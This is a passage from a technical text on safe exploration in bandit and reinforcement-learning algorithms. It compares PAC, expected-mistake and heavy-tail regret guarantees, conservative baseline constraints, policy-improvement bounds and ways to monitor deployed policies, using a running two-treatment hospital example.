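When players see only their own payoffs, requiring good play in every round therefore slows the best rate any algorithm can achieve. When they see each other's actions, the requirement no longer slows the rate, although it may still worsen the constants. With ten actions per player and δ = 0.05, the parameters in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence* make the first phase last at least 48 million rounds, and this phase only lowers the guaranteed gap from 2, the largest possible value, to 1.

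These guarantees also require both players to run the same algorithm. A company that sets its prices this way has no proven limit on its gap if its competitor learns by another method.

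## Allowing for the runs in which the guarantee fails

PAC, uniform-PAC and ULI guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and none limits anything in the remaining runs. For an elimination algorithm, the worst failure is to drop the best arm. Suppose treatment A cures 70 per cent of patients and treatment B cures 50 per cent. If A does badly enough early in the trial, the algorithm removes it and gives every later patient B. It then gets no new evidence about A, so it never corrects the error.

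### What a failure probability of 1 per cent permits

If δ is 0.01 and the agent gives B to all million patients in every failed run, the failures lose 0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000 cures on average over all runs. At this δ, successive elimination loses about 200 cures in a typical successful run, so the failures that the guarantee permits could lose ten times as many cures as the learning. The expected loss from failures grows by 0.002 cures per patient, while the loss from learning stops growing once the agent has dropped B. The loss from failures can therefore exceed the loss from learning in any trial of more than about 100,000 patients.

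The true risk can be far below δ. In the running example, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance of successive elimination ever dropping A is less than one in ten million. The chance is so small because the algorithm's confidence intervals are wide, so B, the worse treatment, would have to look much better than A. But the theorem covers every bandit problem, so someone who relies on it alone has to allow for the full 1 per cent.

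The failure probability δ covers a whole run, however long, but failures add up across runs. A company that runs 1,000 separate trials with δ = 0.01 has to allow for ten failures on average.

If the length of the trial is known, a smaller δ sacrifices few cures. With δ at one in a million, successive elimination typically gives B to about 1,530 patients instead of 1,030, which means 100 fewer cures, but the permitted expected loss from failures falls from 2,000 cures to 0.2. In a run with no planned end, no fixed δ is small enough, because this permitted loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of patients.

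Dann and colleagues prove the general case with a simple agent that makes one random choice before the first round. With probability δ it follows a policy with gap ε forever, and otherwise it follows the best policy forever. Its regret is zero with probability 1 − δ, so it satisfies any regret bound that only has to hold with that probability, but its expected regret after T rounds is δεT. It also satisfies every uniform-PAC and ULI guarantee at the same δ, so even the strictest limit on each round does not usefully bound the average regret over all runs.

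### Two hospitals with the same records

That agent is designed to fail, but Dann and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid the problem. If an algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than T on every two-armed bandit with success-or-failure rewards, it cannot also have a finite PAC bound on all of them for small ε.

Their proof compares two bandits that differ in only one arm. With one choice of their parameter, the first bandit is the running example:

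| | Cure rate of A | Cure rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 70% | 50% |
| Hospital 2 | 70% | 90% |

Suppose that in hospital 1 the agent has some probability β of giving B to at most N patients, however long the trial lasts. The same patient records could arise in hospital 2. A has the same cure rate in both hospitals. On B, a cure is 1.8 times as likely in hospital 2 as in hospital 1, and a failure is one fifth as likely. Any record with at most N patients on B is therefore at least 0.2^N times as likely in hospital 2 as in hospital 1.

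An agent with the same record behaves in the same way, so in hospital 2 it gives B to at most N patients with probability at least 0.2^N · β. But B is the better treatment there, and each patient on A costs 0.2 cures. The agent's expected regret in hospital 2 is at least

0.2 · 0.2^N · β · (T − N),

which grows in proportion to T.

An agent with low expected regret in hospital 2 must therefore, with probability 1, give B to infinitely many patients in hospital 1. If the agent doesn't randomise, each of those treatments counts as a mistake for every ε below 0.2, so the agent makes infinitely many mistakes and no PAC bound can hold.

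Liu and colleagues point out that ULI has this conflict too. A per-round limit that falls to zero as a power of the round number implies a uniform-PAC bound, so it rules out an expected regret bound that grows more slowly than T and holds for every T.

The conflict matters less in a trial of fixed length. For N = 1,030, the factor 0.2^N is about 10^−720, so the loss the proof guarantees would never appear in practice. An agent that knows T can also set δ to 1/T. Failed runs then add at most one cure to its expected regret, since no run can lose more than T cures. The theorem rules out having both guarantees for every T at once, which matters for systems meant to run indefinitely.

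### Exploring for ever with a shrinking probability

Sukenik and Merlis reply that the proof assumes deterministic policies and counts every patient given B as a mistake. If the score is the policy gap (the gap of the randomised rule), giving B with a tiny probability is only a tiny error, so an agent can keep trying B without making infinitely many mistakes.

Here is an invented agent that does so. In round t, it gives the treatment with the worse record with probability 15/t (or 1/2 in the first 30 rounds), and otherwise gives the one with the better record. The sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite, so the agent never stops trying either treatment. When A has the better record, the agent's policy gap is 0.2 × 15/t = 3/t, which is below 0.01 after round 300.

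The agent must also notice if it has ranked the two treatments wrongly. By round t, it has given the less-used treatment to roughly 15 ln t patients. By a rough calculation with Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that A still has the worse record falls faster than 1/t. These chances have a finite sum, so the expected number of rounds in which the agent favours the wrong treatment is finite. The number 15 suits a gap of 0.2, and a smaller gap would need more exploration. Thompson sampling, which chooses treatments by sampling from the posterior distribution over their success rates, doesn't require knowing the gap.

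Sukenik and Merlis build a guarantee on the *expected sample complexity*, E[N_ε], which is the number of mistakes averaged over all possible runs. A mistake is a round whose policy gap exceeds the tolerance ε. An algorithm is *ACE* ("approximately correct in expectation") on a given problem for a given ε if E[N_ε] is finite. It is *U-ACE* (uniformly ACE) if E[N_ε] is finite for every ε above zero.

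The definition contains no δ and excludes no runs. If an agent has any chance of making infinitely many mistakes, its average is infinite. Successive elimination therefore fails this test in the running example, even though its chance of dropping A is below one in ten million. UCB fails too, because it keeps returning to B.

A U-ACE guarantee implies that the policy gap converges to zero with probability 1, whereas uniform-PAC implies this only with probability 1 − δ. The expected mistake count is the sum, over all rounds, of the probability that the policy gap exceeds ε. Under U-ACE this sum is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the gap exceeds ε in only finitely many rounds, with probability 1. Applying this to ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on gives convergence to zero.

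A bound on the expected mistake count E[N_ε] limits expected regret and also yields PAC bounds, because by Markov's inequality the mistake count exceeds E[N_ε]/δ with probability at most δ. These PAC bounds are weak because they grow with 1/δ, whereas standard ones grow only with ln(1/δ). If the expected count is 1,000, the agent makes at most 100,000 mistakes in at least 99 per cent of runs, but the limit rises to a million for 99.9 per cent.

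No deterministic algorithm can be U-ACE on every bandit with success-or-failure rewards. When ε is below the smallest gap, a deterministic algorithm makes a mistake each time it pulls a worse arm, and each such pull adds at most 1 to the regret. Its expected number of mistakes is therefore at least its expected regret. Every algorithm has a problem on which its expected regret grows without limit, so for a deterministic algorithm the expected number of mistakes does too.

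Thompson sampling does qualify. For a version that represents its beliefs by normal distributions, Sukenik and Merlis prove that the expected mistake count is at most of order

(K/ε) · Σ (1/Δ(a)) · ln(3KΔ(a)/ε),

where K is the number of arms and the sum covers every arm a whose gap Δ(a) is at least ε/K. For the two treatments and ε = 0.01 this comes to about 4,800 rounds, before the unstated constant. Whatever the gaps are, the count is at most of order K³/ε². No algorithm can do better than K/ε² on every problem, so the dependence on ε is the best possible but the dependence on K may not be.

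An agent that knows ε in advance can make fewer mistakes. Sukenik and Merlis design one that starts with successive elimination and then gives the treatment with the best record, except that with probability ε/4 it picks at random from all the treatments. The random picks include treatments it has dropped, so it can recover from dropping the best one. On a fixed problem, its expected mistake count grows only like ln(1/ε) as ε shrinks. For a U-ACE algorithm with low expected regret on every problem, the count must reach about 1.9/ε in the running example for arbitrarily small values of ε.

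Knowing ε has its own drawbacks. With ε = 0.01, the elimination phase is so cautious that it typically gives B to about 15,300 patients. After that, random picks give B to 1,250 patients per million indefinitely, because the agent already counts as good enough.

### When the treatment given is what matters

Randomising helps much less if each treatment actually given matters. The agent that explores with probability 15/t gives B to about 35 patients between rounds 100,000 and 1,000,000, and to about 35 more each time the number of rounds grows tenfold after that. Each of these patients loses as much as one who gets B from a deterministic agent.

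The policy gap measures each patient's risk before the draw. Patient 900,000 has a 1 in 60,000 chance of getting the other treatment, which a hospital may reasonably accept. The same chance would be much less reassuring for an action that could kill someone or destroy equipment, because the agent is certain to take it again if the run goes on long enough.

The two-hospital argument still applies in full to realised gaps, because it depends on how many patients receive B, whether the agent chose B by calculation or by chance.

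### How a low average can hide rare disasters

An agent that minimises expected regret never abandons a treatment for good, but it may neglect the best one for a very long time. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study algorithms whose expected regret is the lowest possible in the long run, including the constant in front of ln T. KL-UCB and Thompson sampling are examples. For most continuous reward distributions, they prove that

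P( R(T) > x ) ≈ 1/x

for large x, up to a fixed share of T. (The approximation is loose and gives only the power of x.) In a million rounds, the chance of losing reward in most of them is then roughly one in a million.

The cause is bad luck with the best arm, as KL-UCB shows in the running example. The algorithm scores each treatment by the highest cure rate that is still plausible given its record. If A has failed n times out of n, a simplified version of that score is

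1 − t^(−1/n).

B's score is close to 0.5 once many patients have had it. After n failures in a row, A's score stays below 0.5 until round 2^n, so each further failure doubles the time before the algorithm tries A again. Twenty failures in a row keep A out of use until round 1,048,576. The chance of such a run is 0.3^20, or about one in 29 billion.

For a run of T rounds, the same calculation gives a probability of about T^(−1.74). The probability falls only as a power of T because a handful of failures is enough to mislead the agent. An agent could also go wrong by overrating B, but B would have to keep up an exceptional cure rate over hundreds of thousands of patients, which is exponentially unlikely. Fan and Glynn confirm that in runs with very large regret, the worse arms' averages are close to their true means.

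Success-or-failure rewards make the tail lighter than 1/x, because a long row of failures is much less likely under a cure rate of 0.7 than under 0.5. As the two cure rates get closer, the power of 1/x approaches 1. With normally distributed rewards, the power is 1 whatever the gap. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to much broader classes of rewards. When rewards can take only finitely many values, its upper bound on the tail matches the known lower bound exactly.

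A one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails is usually harmless in a single well-understood trial, but it is a greater concern when a company runs the same algorithm millions of times or when the designer's assumptions are wrong. Fan and Glynn show that the expected regret of a version of KL-UCB designed for normal rewards can grow as a power of T, instead of as ln T, if the best arm's rewards have a larger variance than the designer assumed. The same kind of calculation shows that regret grows at least about as fast as √T if the true variance is twice the assumed one. Rewards that are correlated over time cause similar problems.

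Even when the assumptions are correct, the average squared regret grows at least roughly in proportion to T if the probability that regret exceeds x falls off as about 1/x. Regret can therefore vary widely between runs even when its expected value is low.

To remedy this, Fan and Glynn propose exploring more. Multiplying the amount of exploration by 1 + b changes the tail from 1/x to about 1/x^(1+b) or lighter. Doubling exploration would reduce a risk of one in a million to one in a trillion, but would roughly double the expected regret.

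### Accepting more regret for a lighter tail

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, call an algorithm *light-tailed* if its chance of regret proportional to T is at most exp(−C·T^β), for some positive C and β. This chance must therefore shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/T. They prove that no algorithm can be light-tailed if its expected regret on every problem grows more slowly than every positive power of T. Every algorithm with logarithmic expected regret, such as UCB, is therefore heavy-tailed.

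However, an algorithm can have both a worst-case regret bound of about √T and a light tail. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give one whose chance of regret proportional to T is at most exp(−c√T) for some constant c. It explores more than UCB at the start and less towards the end. No algorithm with a worst-case bound of about √T can make this probability fall at a faster rate.

Lee and Oh (2026), in *Unified Framework of Distributional Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, prove a sharper bound with a very simple rule. After n pulls, an arm's score is its average reward plus c/n, where c is a constant. For K arms, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T rounds is at most

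σ²T ln(4/δ)/c + (3/2)cK + the sum of the arms' gaps,

where σ measures how much the rewards vary and is at most 1/2 for rewards between 0 and 1. The same algorithm satisfies this bound for every δ, so nobody has to choose δ in advance. With c = σ√(T/K), regret is of order √(KT) · ln(1/δ) and expected regret is of order √(KT), with no factor of ln T. A well-known textbook on bandits had conjectured that this was possible.

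For the two treatments and a million patients, c is about 354. The bound limits the loss to 5,300 cures in all but 1 per cent of runs, and to 11,800 in all but one run in a million. The expected loss is at most 2,750 cures. This improves on an elimination guarantee with δ = 0.01, which puts no limit on the loss in the worst 1 per cent of runs.

The large early bonus protects the best arm. After 20 straight failures, A's score is still 354/20, or about 18, so the agent keeps using it. The bonus falls to 0.2, the gap between the treatments, only after about 1,770 patients, and by then A's average is reliable. With probability at least 0.999999, A's score never falls more than about 0.005 below its true cure rate, however unlucky its early patients were.

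The table compares this algorithm, called EQO+, with UCB and KL-UCB over a million patients. The last column gives rough calculations of the chance that bad luck keeps A almost unused until the end of the trial.

| Algorithm | Patients on B in a typical run | Cures lost | Chance that A stays almost unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-UCB | 160 | 32 | 4 × 10^−11 |
| UCB | 690 | 140 | 10^−57 |
| EQO+ | 1,770 | 350 | 10^−260 |

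In this example KL-UCB is the sensible choice, since even its risk of failure is negligible. The ranking could change if the rewards were noisier or the model uncertain, because the risk would be higher and a failure would mean 200,000 fewer cures.

Lee and Oh also examine ordinary UCB-type bonuses, which shrink like 1/√n. In effect, the confidence intervals of such an algorithm can fail with some probability δ_t in round t, and the designer chooses how fast δ_t falls. For any δ smaller than δ_t, the bound guarantees nothing until δ_t has fallen to δ. For a δ of one in a million, the choices compare as follows.

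| Choice of δ_t | Rounds without protection | Growth of regret on a fixed problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(t ln t) | 88,000 | ln T, with the lowest possible constant |
| 1/t² | 1,000 | ln T, with about twice the constant |
| exp(−√t) | 190 | √T |

Tasks with several steps show the same trade-off. Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, give a standard optimistic algorithm a bonus that grows as a power of the number of episodes, which makes extreme losses less likely but raises expected regret. In the same setting, Lee and Oh prove a regret bound that grows as √K in the number of episodes K, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, and depends on δ only through ln(1/δ). Capping their bonus with a UCB-type bonus reduces the growth on a fixed task to ln K, but the bound then grows as a power of 1/δ.

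## Requiring the learner to do no worse than a known policy

A limit that falls with the round number gives little protection at the start. In the running example, the limit 5/√t excludes treatment B only after round 625. But a hospital that tests a new treatment usually has an old one whose cure rate it knows from years of records. It can require the agent not to do much worse than the old treatment, from the first patient on.

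Suppose the hospital's usual treatment, B, cures 50 per cent of patients, and a new treatment, A, cures 70 per cent. The hospital knows B's cure rate but nothing about A, and will accept a loss of at most 10 per cent relative to B.

### A limit on the total shortfall

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, apply this kind of allowance to the running total. If μ₀ is the mean reward of the known arm, α is the allowance and a_s is the arm pulled in round s, they require

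μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t for every round t,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Their example is a company that wants to improve its website but cannot afford to be more than 10 per cent short of its usual revenue at any time, because it needs the cash. A total suits this company, since last month's surplus can pay this month's bills.

The left side minus the right side is the agent's *budget*. With α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, each patient on B adds 0.05 to the budget, and each patient on a treatment that cures nobody subtracts 0.45. Nine patients on B therefore add enough for the agent to try an untested treatment on one patient without the budget falling below zero, however bad the treatment is.

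The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, Conservative UCB, does this in each round:

1. It finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as UCB does.
2. It calculates what the budget would be after pulling that arm, using the lower end of each arm's confidence interval in place of the unknown mean.
3. It pulls the arm if this budget is at least zero, and otherwise pulls the known arm.

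At first the lower bound for A is zero, so about one patient in ten gets A. As results for A accumulate, its lower bound rises, and the patients who have already had A use up less of the budget. With δ = 0.05 and the simpler of the paper's two confidence intervals, the algorithm typically gives B to about 740 patients. From around round 940 it gives everyone A, and its earlier caution results in about 150 fewer cures.

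A cruder method, BudgetFirst, pulls the known arm until the budget is as large as UCB's regret bound for all T rounds. If that bound is 10√T and the trial has a million patients, the budget has to reach 10,000, so the first 200,000 patients get B.

In general, Conservative UCB adds regret of order KL/(αμ₀) to UCB's usual √(KLT), where K is the number of untested arms and L is a logarithmic factor. Wu and colleagues prove that on some problems every algorithm has regret of order at least K/(αμ₀), even if the constraint applies only in the final round. When an adversary chooses the rewards, their algorithm's added regret is of order KL²/(αμ₀)², and they leave open whether that much is necessary.

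*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) makes the added regret independent of T and applies the constraint to the rewards received instead of their means.

### Spending the surplus late in the run

The budget can grow without limit, and the constraint does not restrict when the agent uses it. After 10,000 patients on B, the budget is 500 cures, enough to give the next 1,111 patients a treatment that cures nobody. If the first million patients all got A, the budget would be 250,000 cures, enough for about 555,000 such patients in a row. At the same point, a regret bound of 10√T would allow about 14,400.

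As with weak regret in constrained tasks, good rounds offset bad ones, which may suit the company but not the patients.

Conservative UCB would not waste its budget like this, because UCB's rule for choosing arms prevents it. The constraint would not prevent it, since once the budget is large, the chosen arm always passes step 3 and the algorithm behaves exactly like UCB.

The constraint therefore matters mainly in the early rounds. With a regret bound of 10√T, the expected number of cures among the first T patients is at least 0.7T − 10√T, which is at least 0.45T from round 1,600 onwards. Any algorithm with that bound meets the hospital's constraint from then on, even if its designer had no baseline in mind.

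### A limit in every round

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) requires that in every round t, with probability at least 1 − δ_t, the agent pull an arm whose expected reward is at least b, a threshold somewhat below the known reward of a baseline arm. The agent can't use surplus reward from earlier rounds to make up for an arm below b. This per-round requirement implies the cumulative one, because if every patient's treatment has a cure rate of at least 0.45, the expected number of cures among t patients is at least 0.45t. For the guarantee to hold jointly over all rounds, the failure probabilities δ_t must add up to at most δ.

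Such a rule would stop all learning when the two treatments are separate. A might cure nobody, so giving it to even one patient could break the rule, and the agent cannot find out how good A is without giving it to someone. The agent could give A with probability 0.1, which keeps the expected cure rate at 0.45 or more even if A is useless. But that guarantee holds only before the draw, and a patient who is then given A still faces the risk that it does not work.

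Khezeli and Bitar avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can blend arms. They study a linear bandit whose features could be, for instance, the doses of d drugs, so the expected reward of a blend is the same blend of the rewards. To explore, the agent plays

(1 − ρ) · (a safe arm) + ρ · (a random arm).

The worst random arm can lower the reward only in proportion to ρ, so a small enough ρ keeps every blend above the threshold. In the paper's simulation, the baseline reward is 2.24, the threshold is 80 per cent of that, and ρ is 0.224. The random part varies in every direction, so the agent gradually learns the effect of every drug from small changes in dose.

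The SEGE algorithm plays the arm that looks best if the lower confidence bound on that arm's reward is above the threshold and the agent has enough data in every direction. Otherwise it explores by playing a safe blend that includes the baseline arm. When some arm's lower bound reaches the baseline's known reward, the arm with the highest lower bound replaces the baseline in the blend, so later exploration can start from a better arm. The expected number of exploratory rounds is at most of order √T, and the expected regret is at most of order √T · ln T, which is close to the best possible rate.

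*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) reduces the number of exploratory rounds to order ln T. It sets the threshold at a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's reward. Its two algorithms, one based on UCB and the other on Thompson sampling, choose only actions that are safe for every set of drug effects consistent with the data. When there is too little data, they fall back on a blend.

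Extra caution is expensive. The bound on the number of blended rounds grows as 1/α⁴, so halving the allowance multiplies it by 16. The allowance enters twice. A smaller α forces a smaller random part, and the information from a blended round shrinks with the square of that part. The agent also needs more information before it can leave the blends, because the safe threshold is closer to the baseline. (This second effect is weaker if the agent knows that the baseline is well below the best action.)

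In a simulation with a baseline reward of 0.5 and α = 0.2, the blends of Moradipari and colleagues had an expected reward of about 0.475 in the early rounds, and no round fell below the threshold of 0.4. If the baseline's reward is unknown, the bound on the number of blended rounds grows by a factor of at most four. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) extends the per-round version to several agents, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same kind of blend to learn several tasks together.

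Khezeli and Bitar also used 250 simulated runs to compare SEGE with CLUCB, an algorithm that enforces only the cumulative constraint. CLUCB broke the per-round limit early on, while SEGE never did. But SEGE's regret grew faster at first because it could explore only in small steps.

A per-round baseline limit gives patients stronger protection than a falling limit on the gap, but only in the early rounds. If no patient may get a treatment with a cure rate below 0.45, the gap can never exceed 0.25. The falling limit 5/√t is looser than this before round 400 and tighter after it.

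### Baselines for tasks with several steps

In a task with several steps, an action can look safe and still do harm later. In the earlier two-visit example, the painkiller gives more immediate relief than the slower drug, but its total value is a quarter lower. If the slower drug is the baseline, a rule that compares only immediate rewards would allow the painkiller.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, consider several ways to define the constraint. Comparing the rewards actually received is too strict, because even the best policy can fall behind the baseline through bad luck. Comparing expected rewards over all possible runs of the algorithm is impractical, because the agent sees only one run. They settle on the expected rewards of the policies the agent actually used. For episodic tasks this means

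V^(π₁) + … + V^(π_k) ≥ (1 − α) · k · V^(baseline) for every episode k,

with high probability. This is the constraint of Wu and colleagues with episodes as rounds, so a surplus from good episodes can still pay for bad ones.

Their main algorithm, CUCRL2, is for tasks without resets. Before each phase, it computes an optimistic policy and uses pessimistic estimates to check whether following it would satisfy the constraint. If not, it follows the baseline for that phase. Returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget immediately, because exploration may have left the agent in a bad state that the baseline would never have reached. The proof assumes that no policy can leave the agent stuck in one part of the task.

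CUCRL2 estimates transition probabilities, which is impractical in large tasks. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) gives the first regret bound for conservative exploration without estimating these probabilities.

### Policies that improve at every update

An agent that only has to do as well as a fixed baseline can find a much better policy and then fall back to the baseline's level. A stronger requirement is that each new policy be at least as good as the last.

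The classic method is *conservative policy iteration*, which Kakade and Langford (2002) introduced in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It starts from a current policy and a candidate that appears better in most states. Replacing the current policy outright is risky because the candidate may lead to states that the current policy rarely visits, where the candidate's choices are untested. The new policy therefore follows the candidate with a small probability β at each step and the current policy otherwise.

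Write Adv for the average benefit of taking one action from the candidate and then returning to the current policy, measured in the states that the current policy visits. Let M be the largest size of this benefit (or harm) in any state, and let γ be the discount factor, meaning that a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k as much as one now. Kakade and Langford prove that the improvement is at least

β/(1 − γ) · ( Adv − 2βγM / (1 − γ(1 − β)) ).

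For small β, the gain is proportional to β. Harm is possible only when the agent takes a second action from the candidate after the first has changed its path, and the chance of that is proportional to β². So a small enough step always helps if Adv is positive. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and Adv = 0.1, the recommended β is 0.0025, or one action in 400. The guaranteed improvement is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

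Before each update, the algorithm estimates Adv to within ε/3. It updates if the estimate is at least 2ε/3 and stops otherwise. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update improves the policy, and the algorithm stops after at most 72/ε² candidates, which is 7,200 for ε = 0.1.

The guaranteed improvement may not protect each round, because it is an average over starting states that the designer chooses, usually spread widely so that the agent learns about rare situations. Kakade and Langford point out that performance from the real starting states cannot always improve at the same time. A hospital's policy could improve on average across a mixture of common and rare conditions while its actual patients, most of whom have common ones, do slightly worse.

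Second, to estimate Adv, the agent has to restart from the chosen states and take a random action partway through each trial run. The successive policies improve, but the trial runs deviate from them. This is harmless in a simulator, but a hospital would have to give some patients randomly chosen treatments.

### What TRPO keeps of the guarantee

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the improvement bound from mixtures to any randomised policy, including neural networks. Their bound is

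performance of new policy ≥ L − C · D, with C = 4γM/(1 − γ)².

L is the performance the new policy would have if it visited the same states as the old one. D measures how much the action probabilities have changed, using the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence in any state. M is now the largest advantage of any single action. When the new policy equals the old one, D is zero and the right side equals the old performance. Choosing the policy that maximises the right side therefore never makes performance worse.

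The bound's guarantee covers only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, C is 39,600. If the divergence is 0.01, the step size that Schulman and colleagues allowed in their robot experiments, the penalty is 396. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing for a step of that size.

TRPO, the practical algorithm, replaces the theorem's penalty with a fixed cap on the divergence. It caps the average divergence over states because checking the maximum is impractical, so the policy may change drastically in a rare state. It also ignores errors in the estimated advantages. Schulman and colleagues report that TRPO still tends to improve steadily, and that capping the average had a similar effect to capping the maximum on a pole-balancing task, the only one where they could use the maximum. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later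 proved a limit on how much worse such a step can make the policy, which is weaker than a guarantee that it never gets worse.

Recent work has not closed the gap. Two 2026 papers address the training of language models. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* presents the same bound as the basis of trust-region methods, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* again replaces the worst case with an average over a batch to make the calculation manageable. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), neither conservative policy iteration nor its successor, safe policy iteration, yet has a version that keeps the guarantee at every step when the agent approximates values with a function.

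### Testing a new policy on held-out data

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, replace the worst-case formula with a statistical test. The user chooses a minimum performance and a failure probability δ. The algorithm then

1. collects data with the current policy and sets four fifths of them aside;
2. uses the remaining fifth to choose one candidate policy;
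3. calculates a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the data it set aside, and accepts the candidate only if this bound reaches the minimum.

The split matters because searching through many policies will turn up some that look good by luck. Testing even two candidates on the same data could double the failure probability.

Because the data come from the old policy, the algorithm reweights them by multiplying each outcome by the probability of the recorded actions under the candidate policy and dividing by their probability under the old one. Suppose the hospital has been giving A to a random 10 per cent of patients and B to the rest, which cures 52 per cent overall. To judge a policy that gives everyone A, the algorithm counts each cure on A as 10 and everything else as 0. The average is unbiased but very noisy. By a rough calculation with δ = 0.05, the lower bound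 reaches 0.52 after about 540 held-out patients, or 680 patients in all. Until then, the hospital treats every patient under its usual policy.

Thomas and colleagues compare three ways to calculate the bound. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must rock its way out of a valley, a method with no extra assumptions needed 900 episodes to approve a change, or 400 when the candidate was chosen more carefully. Bootstrapping, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data, needed as few as 50, but its failure rate can exceed δ. In practice, fewer than 0.6 per cent of approvals on this task were wrong, when up to 5 per cent were allowed. They also tried conservative policy iteration on a small grid task, where it made no changes within the roughly 1,400 episodes they plotted.

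The guarantee in "High Confidence Policy Improvement" is weaker than the title suggests. The user normally sets the minimum performance at that of the first policy, so a later policy may be worse than the one it replaces and still pass. The failure probability also applies to each test separately. The paper originally bounded the failure probability over k tests by 2δ, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the bound to kδ. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 at 20 tests and so guarantees nothing. A user who plans many tests has to divide the permitted failure probability among them, as Khezeli and Bitar do among rounds.

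### When the baseline is mediocre

An agent that gives B to all million patients satisfies every requirement described here. Its total never falls behind the baseline, no patient gets anything worse than usual, and its policy never deteriorates, but it loses 200,000 cures. The cumulative constraint alone implies only that regret is at most 0.25T, and the per-round version only that the gap never exceeds 0.25. Separate theorems about how Conservative UCB and SEGE explore show that their regret is low.

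A policy that keeps improving can also stop improving well short of the best one. When conservative policy iteration stops, no candidate policy has an average advantage of 2ε or more in the states that the current policy visits. Kakade and Langford bound the remaining gap by 2ε/(1 − γ)² times a factor that measures how poorly the chosen starting states cover those that the best policy visits. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is at least 2, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1 on their scale.

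High-confidence improvement can fail to start. If the hospital has always given B, its records contain no patient on A, so the reweighted estimate for a policy that gives everyone A is zero. The test rejects that policy however many patients the hospital treats, because the trusted policy never produces data on A.

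## Measuring the policy in use in a deployed system

In a real deployment, nobody knows how well the best policy would do, so nobody can observe the gap between it and the policy in use. A hospital that has cured 65 per cent of its recent patients cannot tell whether its gap is zero or 0.3. It can, however, estimate the value of its current policy and compare it with the value of another. If an older policy is better by 0.05, the current gap is at least 0.05. If the current policy is better, its gap could still be large, because both policies may be poor.

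### Versions, comparison groups and sample sizes

The operator should save every version of the policy, along with the dates it was in use and the probability with which it chose each action. The operator can then return to an earlier version and use the probabilities to estimate how a different policy would have done.

Success rates also change for reasons unrelated to the policy. If patients arrive sicker in winter, the cure rate falls under any policy. To separate the policy's effect from the season's, the operator can assign a random share of patients to a fixed older version of the policy and compare the two groups over the same period.

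Suppose the older version succeeds with 70 per cent of users and the new one may have slipped to 65 per cent. The operator accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. The standard formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.70 · 0.30 + 0.65 · 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

users per version. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. The required number grows with the inverse square of the drop, so small drops are very expensive to detect.

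| New success rate | Users per version, one test at a planned size | Users per version, continuous monitoring | Users in total if 5% stay on the old version, one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 350 | 680 | 3,500 |
| 0.65 | 1,370 | 2,630 | 13,900 |
| 0.69 | 33,300 | 63,700 | 347,000 |

A service with 1,000 users a day needs almost three days to compare two versions that differ by 0.05. If it updates its policy every day, no version gets enough users, and the operator can only estimate an average over several versions. Most bandit algorithms update even more often, after every round. The limits in the theory are also much smaller than 0.05. At round 1,000,000, 5/√t is 0.005, and detecting a drop of that size takes about 132,000 users per version.

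### Estimates that stay valid while the data come in

If an operator finds an ordinary confidence interval inconclusive, collects more data and checks again, the chance of a false alarm rises above the interval's stated error rate. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with *confidence sequences*. Like UBEV's intervals, these hold at every sample size simultaneously with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent.

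The operator can check such an interval after every user and stop at any time, but the interval is wider. The continuous-monitoring column above is a rough calculation for a standard confidence sequence tuned to be narrow near that sample size, which requires about 1.9 times as many users. A larger drop would trigger the alarm sooner.

The same method can estimate a policy's value from data collected under other policies, by reweighting the outcomes as Thomas and colleagues do. The weight w_t is the probability of the action under the policy of interest divided by its probability under the policy in use in round t. The policy in use may change after every round, and every weight is 1 when the policy of interest is the one in use.

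The lower end of the interval comes from an imaginary bet. A gambler who thinks the policy's value exceeds some number v starts with a stake of 1 and, after each round, multiplies it by

1 + λ_t · (w_t R_t − v),

where R_t is the reward and λ_t is a bet size chosen from earlier data, small enough that the stake never goes negative. If v is the true value, the game is fair, and the stake in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The method therefore rules out any v at which the gambler's stake has reached 20. The smallest remaining v is a lower bound that holds in all rounds together with probability at least 95 per cent.

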